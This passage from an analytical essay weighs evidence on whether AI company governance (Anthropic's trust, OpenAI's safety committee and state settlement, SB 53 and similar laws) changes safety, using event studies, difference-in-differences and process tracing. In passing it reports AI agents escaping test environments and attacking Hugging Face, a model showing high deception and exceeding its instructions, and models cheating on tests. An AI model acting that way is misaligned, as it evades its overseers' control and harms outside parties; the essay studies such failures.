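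Little changed in November 2024 except the trust's legal rights. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later, so a study of the earlier date would compare two periods in which they were a minority. The legal date is too weak an instrument because it did not change who sat on the board.

The board did change in April 2026, but the trustees chose when to make their appointments, and they may have acted because of something happening at Anthropic. The timetable was not completely fixed either. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and directors could amend the arrangement together until the trust gained its majority, and a large enough majority of shareholders could do so without the trustees' consent.

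The timing can therefore be evidence only of whether managers changed their behaviour when the trust gained the legal right to a majority, not of what a board with such a majority does. A company could get better evidence by fixing calendar dates that no fundraising can bring forward and having new directors ready to start on those dates.

### What share prices can't measure

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can measure how investors react to news about its trust. To estimate how a share normally moves, Cuñat and colleagues required at least 15 days of returns, ending two months before the event. By that standard, the earliest event researchers could study at Anthropic would be in about mid-February 2027.

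The more important limit is that a share price measures what a company is worth to its shareholders, which may rise when safety falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety committee blocks a release at a company worth $1 trillion. The release would have earned the company $10 billion and caused an expected $30 billion of harm, of which the company would have paid $2 billion. Blocking it costs shareholders $8 billion, so the share price falls by 0.8%, even though it spares everyone else an expected $28 billion of harm. The price might well rise if the company then abolished the committee.

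Share prices can still help show whether investors think a structure has real power. If Anthropic's trust gained a veto over releases and the share price fell, investors probably expected the trust to use it. An unchanged price would be harder to interpret, because investors might have seen the news coming, or might expect the trust to block only releases that would have lost money anyway. With one company, only large effects are detectable. If Anthropic's shares are as noisy as those in Cuñat and colleagues' study, their movement would have to differ from the market's by about 4.6% to be statistically significant, so the 0.8% fall in the example would be too small to detect.

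OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without warning in November 2023. The surprise would help an event study, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and there seems to be no sound estimate of how investors valued the dismissal. The nearest substitute is the share price of Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's shares fell by 1.7% on the Friday of the dismissal and rose by about 2% on the Monday, after it announced that it would hire Altman. Moves of this size are common on ordinary days, and Microsoft had many other businesses that could affect its price.

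A larger fall in Microsoft's share price would also have been ambiguous. Atanasov and Black point out that when a board replaces a chief executive, investors also learn about the company's past performance and the board. Microsoft's shareholders may have feared that a more cautious OpenAI would earn less, or that the board's handling of the dismissal would drive away its staff, and we can't separate the two fears using the share price.

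## AI laws and settlements as natural experiments

After the financial crisis, Congress made banks set up risk committees, and researchers could compare the banks that had to change with those that didn't. New rules and agreements may also change how AI companies are governed, which could allow similar comparisons. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for developers of the most capable models, the European Union has a code of practice, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have agreed terms with OpenAI about its structure.

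### What the rules require of boards

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

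New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

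| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the framework duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nothing specific |
| RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 | Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing risk but choose their own board structure |
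| OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware | OpenAI | In force since October 2025 | A safety committee, two directors who sit only on the foundation's board, and a majority of independent directors on the business's board |

The two American statutes in the table change what companies disclose but not who sits on their boards. SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover, and the ninth is "internal governance practices" for carrying out the rest. A company could satisfy this by describing a committee of its own managers. Illinois goes further by requiring outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That could give researchers better data on safety.

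### How the candidates compare

None of the four meets all five of Atanasov and Black's conditions for a good shock:

| | Strong? | From outside, and lasting? | As if by lot? | Similar controls? | Only through governance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weak | Partly: companies lobbied, and Congress may override it | No: it covers all the largest developers | Hardly any | No: it also protects whistleblowers |
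| RAISE Act | Weaker, because California already regulates the same companies | Partly, for the same reasons | No | Hardly any | No: it also creates a regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | No: companies choose whether to sign | No | Some companies that haven't signed | No: it also covers testing and security |
| OpenAI's agreement | Strong compared with OpenAI's first plan, weak compared with its previous structure | Partly: the two sides negotiated | No: OpenAI's own restructuring led to it | Few | No: investors' rights changed too |

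SB 53 is a weak natural experiment because it required little that the largest companies weren't already doing. In the law itself, the California Legislature notes that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. Brookings also finds that much of the law codifies what major companies claimed to do. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, considered the bar low, telling Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

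The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had failed to meet even this standard. It made a similar allegation in September about missing assessments of loss-of-control risk, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, and companies can respond by promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one only allows it to ask for their input. The older framework remains in effect, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI tests less. But a researcher who scored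 only the new framework might conclude that the law had made the company less safe.

The companies also helped to shape the laws. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI wrote to California's governor urging the state not to duplicate federal safety efforts. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. Much the same happened with New York's law, according to Andrews, then a reporter for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Both bills once required outside evaluations but lost that requirement before they became law. The provisions that remain after lobbying are probably the ones that change companies' conduct least, so a study that found no effect would be weak evidence of what a tougher law could do.

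Companies also cannot be sure that the laws will last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. A draft bill from a House Republican and a House Democrat would bar states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A company that expects a law to disappear has little reason to reorganise its board in response.

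### Too few companies near the thresholds

The leading AI developers are too far above the $500 million revenue threshold for a regression discontinuity. That includes xAI, at least since it joined SpaceX, because affiliates' revenue counts. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published safety frameworks. Even if all 12 were close to the threshold, a study would have fewer companies than the 14 treated banks in the Dodd-Frank research, which were too few to detect a modest effect.

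Another problem with the computing threshold is that a developer can plan a training run to stay just below 10²⁶ operations. The EU's lower threshold covers more companies, but the EU can also designate models below it, so the threshold doesn't cleanly separate covered models from uncovered ones.

New York's law could have provided a useful comparison with California's. The original bill used a different test for coverage, which included a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so some companies might have come under only one of the two laws. Lawmakers instead adopted California's definitions, which is simpler for companies but removes that comparison. Developers also can't avoid New York's law by moving, because it covers models that operate in the state wherever the developer is based.

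### The OpenAI settlement

Only the agreement with OpenAI deals directly with boards. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a business under the non-profit's control. In 2024, it proposed a restructuring that would have ended this control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the original plan after "engagement and prompting" from both. It proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would still control.

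The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the final terms, and Delaware announced very similar conditions the next day. Besides leaving the appointment of the business's directors to the foundation, the main terms on governance are:

- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
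- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation, with the power to require safeguards or halt a release.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and see its directors' papers.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the foundation's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

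The agreement made the committee's existing power to halt releases harder to take away. According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, and the foundation's board had defined the committee's authority in September 2024.

Comparing OpenAI before and after the agreement could miss the agreement's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee delayed three risky releases a year both before and after the agreement, but would have delayed none under OpenAI's original plan. The comparison would show no effect, although the agreement preserved three delays a year. The right comparison is with OpenAI under its original plan, which nobody can observe because the attorneys general prevented it.

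Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models. Not For Private Gain found no public details about when or why it did so, so we can't tell whether the requests came before or after the agreement. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and all its members are part-time.

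### Overlapping boards and Christiano's appointment

Kolter was at first the only foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. In July 2026, the foundation appointed two directors from the finance industry, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. It could have met the requirement for a second such director by keeping one of them off the business's board.

It met the requirement on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

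The agreement required one more separate director, but that director didn't have to be an AI safety expert or join the safety committee. OpenAI could have met the requirement with a banker who never discussed model releases. It chose Christiano, so any effect of his expertise is partly an effect of that choice. A law that required every AI company to add a separate director might achieve much less.

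The timing is also a problem, because the appointment followed the attack on Hugging Face and a summer of criticism. Incidents tend to become less frequent after an unusually bad period, so if OpenAI has fewer in 2027, some of the drop would probably have happened without Christiano.

Christiano's appointment as an OpenAI director may also affect other companies. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all model evaluations there, including those of other companies' models. His appointment therefore removed an expert evaluator of rivals' models, which makes those companies slightly worse controls for OpenAI.

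Christiano doesn't want people to treat his appointment to OpenAI's board as evidence of safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Imposed or negotiated?

OpenAI negotiated the settlement under legal pressure. The attorneys general could have opposed the restructuring, and in the memorandum California promised not to object if OpenAI kept to the terms. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes "extensive negotiations" and concessions that the state secured, and Jennings also called the negotiation long and intensive.

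The decision to keep the non-profit in control seems closest to an imposed change, since OpenAI had first proposed the opposite. It is less clear that the detailed terms were imposed. OpenAI presumably resisted the most burdensome terms and more easily accepted those it already followed, such as the committee's power over releases. The agreement's date also reflects OpenAI's own plans, because the company chose to restructure. And OpenAI announced its revised plan months before the signing, which gave managers time to adapt.

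The only-through condition fails more clearly. The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' profits, so OpenAI took on stronger safety commitments and a stronger profit motive at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The memorandum also made senior managers available for quarterly meetings with the attorney general's office. If managers became more careful, it might be because of these meetings rather than the board.

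Outside pressure on OpenAI grew further in late 2026. California subpoenaed the company, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents. In November, California sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

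That number can't show whether the settlement worked, because there is no equivalent figure for earlier years or for rivals that didn't face a similar investigation. SB 53 won't provide comparable figures soon, because it exempts companies' incident reports to the state from California's public records law.

### An estimate from real scores

Despite these problems, it is worth seeing what the available data would show. The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies in its winter 2025 index, published in December, and scored the same eight again in summer 2026. We can treat OpenAI as the treated company and the other seven as controls, and use difference-in-differences:

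| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Change minus the average change of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | +0.44 |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
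| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | −0.44 |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, while the other seven fell by an average of 0.18. The estimated effect is

(2.28 − 2.31) − (−0.18) = +0.15

Taken at face value, the settlement raised OpenAI's score by 0.15 points.

A permutation test shows how easily such a gap could arise by chance. We pretend that each company in turn signed the agreement, and compare its change with the average change of the other seven, as in the last column. We then rank the eight gaps. If the agreement had no effect and all eight companies were equally likely to sign it, OpenAI's gap would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

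Five of the eight companies, including OpenAI, have a gap of at least 0.15 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 5/8, or 0.625, so the data give no reason to think that the settlement affected the score, though they don't rule out an effect.

With eight companies, this test could not have produced a significant result. Even if OpenAI had the largest gap, the p-value would be 1/8, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With one treated company, the test needs at least 20 companies in total to reach that threshold. If two of the eight had signed such agreements, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/28, or 0.036, because there are 28 possible pairs.

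An ordinary t-test can produce lower p-values because it assumes the companies' changes follow a bell curve. But OpenAI would still have needed a gap of about 0.73 points, roughly the difference between a C and a B−.

### What undermines the estimate

The most serious flaw is that the first score does not predate the settlement. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the institute collected evidence for the winter edition until 8 November, 11 days later. Its reviewers had already commented on OpenAI's new structure. The calculation so compares OpenAI shortly after the settlement with OpenAI nine months after it, and misses any effect already included in the first score.

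The index also changed. It had 35 indicators in winter and 37 in summer, and the number on current harms rose from seven to nine. The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, and only six people served both times. Difference-in-differences can't correct for these changes if a new indicator or reviewer favours some companies over others.

Two companies, xAI and DeepSeek, account for nearly all of the estimated effect. xAI is a poor control because it had its own change of ownership between the two editions, when it joined SpaceX. Excluding xAI lowers the estimate from 0.15 to 0.10, and excluding DeepSeek as well lowers it to 0.01.

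The score also leaves out much of what happened at OpenAI, because the summer edition appeared in July 2026, before most details of the Hugging Face attack became public. As a result, OpenAI seems to do slightly better than its rivals over a period when its agents were already escaping their test environment. The index also awards points for governance, so a settlement could raise the overall score without changing any model.

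The same scores are equally unhelpful for judging the EU Code. In the winter edition, the institute urged Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to sign it. Their scores then fell by an average of 0.17, while the scores of the other four companies, which had signed at least part of the Code, fell by an average of 0.16. The companies chose for themselves whether to sign, and did so before the winter edition, so the 0.01 difference is almost no evidence about the Code's effect.

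### Building a synthetic OpenAI

The average of seven companies is a crude control. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud differ from OpenAI in size, country and much else, yet they count as much as Anthropic. Synthetic control is a method for choosing better weights when only one company or country undergoes a change. The researcher builds an artificial control from a weighted average of the others:

synthetic OpenAI = w₁ × company 1 + w₂ × company 2 + …

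The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The researcher chooses them so that the synthetic company's record matches the real company's as closely as possible over a long period before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the two records after the change.

A match over many periods is reassuring because a bad mixture would probably have drifted away from OpenAI at some point. The index offers only the winter score (which isn't really from before the settlement), and many mixtures match a single number perfectly:

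| Synthetic OpenAI | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | OpenAI's gap in summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% Anthropic, 61% Google DeepMind | 2.31 | 2.26 | +0.02 |
| 78% Anthropic, 22% DeepSeek | 2.31 | 2.18 | +0.10 |
| 77% Anthropic, 23% Meta | 2.31 | 2.35 | −0.07 |

The settlement appears to help, do almost nothing or do harm, depending on which mixture we pick. The first mixture looks most sensible because Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble OpenAI most, but that is a judgement the data can't confirm.

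Every mixture also has to include at least 39% Anthropic, the only company that scored above OpenAI in winter. But Anthropic, the main control company, had its own governance change between the two editions, when directors chosen by its trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. If that change made Anthropic safer, the comparison would understate any benefit from OpenAI's settlement.

Researchers usually test a synthetic control by permutation, building a synthetic version of each untreated company and comparing the gaps between actual and synthetic scores. That fails for Anthropic, which has the highest score, because no average of the other companies' scores can equal it. Dropping Anthropic would leave seven companies and raise the lowest possible p-value to 1/7, or 0.14.

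### What more frequent data would add

AI companies release new models every few months, and an outside tester could test each one on the same private tasks. A record of cheating rates by release date, for example, would show whether OpenAI and its rivals followed similar trends before October 2025. It could also show whether a change began around that date or a year later, which two index scores can't show.

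Testers could still build some of this record afterwards by running today's tests on models from 2024, if those models are still available. They can't inspect how a company made decisions that year. They would need to compare OpenAI's models with rivals' models of the same age, since an older model may cheat less only because it isn't capable enough to find a way.

With monthly data, researchers could also run a permutation test on dates. They would treat each of, say, 24 months as the settlement date and count how often OpenAI's record relative to its rivals shifted at least as much as it did around the real date. The lowest possible p-value would be 1/24, or 0.042. However, the test assumes that a shift is equally likely in any month, which may not hold because one new training method can affect several models in a row.

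Testing more models doesn't add companies to the sample, and testing more often can't separate the effects of the settlement from those of ending the profit cap. Data on released models also miss part of the Safety and Security Committee's purpose, because if the committee stops a dangerous model from being released, that model never appears in the data.

SB 53 may be more useful as a source of data than as a natural experiment. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These reports began too late to show OpenAI's practices before its settlement, but they cover eight months before Christiano joined. Researchers could check whether OpenAI's assessments became more thorough relative to those of rivals after September 2026, although the lawsuit and the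 subpoena could also explain any difference.

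## Documents and testimony from inside AI companies

Comparisons between AI companies provide weak evidence, largely because there are so few companies, but researchers can also study a single decision in detail. When OpenAI delays a model, for example, someone suggests the delay and someone agrees to it, and they usually leave emails, test reports or minutes behind. Process tracing uses such evidence about each step to work out what caused the decision. Historians and accident investigators reason in a similar way.

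This method works without a control company, but only if rival explanations predict different evidence. Suppose OpenAI delays a model by a month, and someone claims its Safety and Security Committee caused the delay. Managers might instead have chosen to wait, or a shortage of computing power might have forced them to. All three explanations predict a delay, so we can't use the delay alone to choose between them.

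### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if a claim is true. If the committee caused a delay, for example, managers must have briefed it before the delay. If they didn't, the claim that it caused the delay is almost certainly false. Evidence of a briefing would support the claim only slightly, because managers are supposed to brief the committee on major releases anyway.

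In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as minutes in which managers ask to release the model and the committee refuses. Finding those minutes would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find them wouldn't refute it, because minutes are often brief and the chair may have objected by phone.

Bayes' rule puts both tests on the same scale:

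odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

P stands for probability, and odds of 1 mean that the claim is as likely to be true as false. Here is what the two tests do to a claim that starts at 50%, with invented numbers:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if we find it | Probability if we search and don't |
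|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers briefed the committee before the delay (hoop test) | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |
| Minutes record a refusal (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

In the first row, finding the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.70, which raises them from 1 to 1.4, or a probability of 58%. The last column applies only to someone who has searched the files, so an outsider who has never seen the minutes has no reason to lower the probability to 41%.

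### Why the board dismissed Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It gave no examples, and many people assumed that the real dispute was about safety. If so, the dismissal would be the most dramatic use of a governance power for safety at any AI company so far.

The board that took over after Altman's return commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. As Stokel-Walker notes, the review found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

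Suppose we start at 50% that safety was the main reason. If it wasn't, the review would very probably have reached the conclusion it did, so let that chance be 90%. If it was, the review might still have reached the same conclusion, because the new directors were working with Altman and had a company to steady. Let that chance be 50%. Then

odds after = 1 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56

and the probability that safety was the main reason falls from 50% to 36%. The result depends mostly on how far we trust the review. Someone who thinks it had an 85% chance of ruling out safety even if safety was the reason would end at 49%, and someone who puts that chance at 10% would end at 10%.

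The former directors' accounts point in both directions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who voted for the dismissal, wrote when she left the board that the directors had not been trying to slow down OpenAI's work. This is fairly strong evidence, because saying the opposite would probably have won her more support from people worried about AI. But in a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The review's investigators interviewed the former directors, so her statements and the review are not independent, and multiplying the odds once for each would count some evidence twice.

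More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. Musk sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several people who took part in the events of 2023 testified under oath.

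Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, helped organise Altman's dismissal and wrote a 52-page document. He testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to a report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year. This suggests a slower cause than the one in the popular theory, that the board panicked over one frightening new model.

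Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Reports of sworn testimony can conflict. The Standard reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. The Standard's version fits the rest of her testimony better, but a researcher should check the transcript.

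One of the directors' complaints did concern a model release. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial, describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Microsoft had begun testing the model there before OpenAI's internal safety board approved it.

The review and the testimony conflict less than they seem to, because part of the difference is over what counts as a safety reason. A board that can't believe what the chief executive says about safety checks has a trust problem, but it also can't oversee safety. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards predicts this kind of conflict, because a chief executive who values control tells a stricter board less. The most likely explanation is that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that what he told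 them about safety was one of several reasons. Nothing public suggests that they were trying to stop a particular AI model.

### What his return shows about formal power

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it. The directors reinstated him because OpenAI might otherwise have collapsed. Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to rebuild the company there, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many of OpenAI's top researchers would have followed. Sutskever, who voted to bring Altman back, testified that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

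The claim that legal authority is enough for a board to get its way fails a hoop test, because the dismissal did not last. A board's real power also depends on whether staff and investors accept its decisions and how easily they can go elsewhere. Microsoft, the investor in this case, gained influence by securing a non-voting seat on the new board, although it later gave up the seat.

The crisis doesn't show that a board must always lose. OpenAI's directors barely explained themselves, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had concealed. More people might have sided with the directors if they had shown staff evidence that Altman had misled the board about safety. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also far more drastic than delaying a model by a month, and a delay gives staff much less reason to leave. The crisis is therefore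 better evidence about the limits of a board's strongest power than about the limits of its everyday powers.

Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. Its directors could in principle dismiss the chief executive, and the founders couldn't vote those directors out, but the staff could still leave.

### Has OpenAI's safety committee changed a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have asked for delays, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it caused any. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in autumn 2025 that the committee's work covered everything from catastrophic weapons to users' mental health, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release (Fortune, 2025).

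Kolter said more in May 2026, when he testified under oath about the two delays the committee had requested. His testimony is close to conclusive evidence that the committee has used its power, because he is unlikely to have invented the requests when OpenAI's files could contradict him. But it is much weaker evidence that the requests changed anything, because managers might have refused them or might already have planned to wait.

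The date of the testimony rules out some candidates for the two models, including every model that OpenAI delayed in the summer and autumn of 2026. One of the two could be the open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that OpenAI had planned to release in July 2025. Altman postponed it about a week before the planned launch because the team needed more time to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). We would expect the same announcement whether the committee had asked for the delay or Altman had decided on it himself.

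The delays of 2026 are better documented. They concern Astra, a model that OpenAI was then developing:

- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, roughly the ability to break into well-protected systems without human help. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).
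- **18 August.** The company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).
- **1 September.** OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August (*Path to Astra* (2026)).
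- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview* (2026)).
- **28 September.** It confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in any of the four posts from August and early September. This is slight evidence against the committee having caused the delays, because OpenAI had just promised two attorneys general that it would respect its safety committee and so had a reason to publicise the committee's work. But managers may have preferred to take the credit, or the committee's proceedings may be confidential.

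The August pause also has a good explanation that doesn't involve the committee. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had made the matter urgent. But a company can weaken or break a written commitment, and by then OpenAI and three rivals had all weakened earlier pledges to hold back dangerous models. Managers may have kept this commitment partly because they expected the committee to object if they didn't.

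The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra could reveal more about who has power, because no published threshold seems to have required it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government made OpenAI do it. The delay was bad for OpenAI's business, since it came a day before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

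Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days before this announcement. Joining beforehand was necessary for him to influence it, but doesn't show that he did (it is only a hoop test). Jain's team could have recommended the same thing without him, and poor test results are reason enough by themselves. To credit the committee, we would need to know whether managers still planned to launch the model after seeing those results.

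The decision may have improved safety, whoever made it. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. We would need GPT-6.1's rate on the same tests to know how much the extra work achieved.

### Has Anthropic's trust changed a safety decision?

No public evidence shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has changed a safety decision at Anthropic. The trustees have appointed directors and advised managers, but that doesn't show that any model or policy would have been different without them. At least three decisions from 2026 are worth tracing.

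Internal documents and testimony could show whether Anthropic's trust influenced the company's decision in February to weaken its pledge to pause. The policy at the time required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees presumably gave an opinion. If the first draft dropped the promise entirely, and managers added the conditional version after the trustees objected, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the trust changed the policy. If the trustees saw only the final text and approved it the same day, the trust probably made little difference.

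In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's trustees or the directors they had chosen might have asked for this caution, but a company that feared lawsuits or a ban would have been just as cautious.

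In August, Anthropic decided not to slow down. Days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This does not necessarily count against the trust, even though the company with the more unusual ownership was the one that carried on. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had a model that might be at its critical threshold, so Anthropic may have had less reason to pause, and its trustees may have checked that this was so.

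### What silence can mean

The lack of a public veto by the trust fits both an idle body and one whose power deters managers. It also fits a third possibility, that the trustees do object and everyone keeps it confidential. More detailed records could separate the three:

| Evidence | Idle body | Power that deters | Confidential objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public veto | None | Rarely any | None |
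| Managers' early drafts | No sign that they considered the body's views | Managers add safeguards because they expect objections | Managers may leave risky plans in |
| Minutes of the body's meetings | Few questions | Questions, but few refusals | Refusals or demands for changes |

If the chance of seeing no public veto is 100% when the trust is idle and 95% when its power deters managers, then seeing none multiplies the odds that the trust is idle by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. That raises a probability of 50% to about 51%. Another year without a veto would hardly help. Bank risk-committee chairs reported little disagreement with managers, which left the same uncertainty about whether their committees were idle or deterred managers.

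OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay, and outsiders learned of this only because the committee's chair had to testify under oath in a rival's lawsuit. There is therefore a serious possibility that oversight bodies act without the public knowing. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees in the same way, so their silence is even weaker evidence that they have not acted.

That is no reason for outsiders to assume the trust works. Silence should barely change their view, so a sceptic with a low opinion of such bodies has no reason to raise it. Anthropic could easily provide evidence if it has any.

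### How far to trust insiders and experts

People who have worked at an AI company know things that no outside test can reveal, but those who speak publicly are not typical of them. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company had become more focused on commercial products. She was concerned that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also said OpenAI had dissolved two teams that worked on the safety of advanced AI, including her own.

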